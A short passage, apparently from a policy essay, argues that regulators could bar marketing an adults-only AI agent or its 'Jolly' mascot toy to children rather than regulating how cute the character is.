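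Narrower rules could avoid most of these drawbacks. A regulator could stop a company from advertising an adults-only agent in children's games, or from selling a Jolly toy for 6-year-olds, while leaving the character in the app. Adults would lose almost nothing, and the regulator would have to prove where the company put its mascot, which is far easier than proving that the mascot is too cute.
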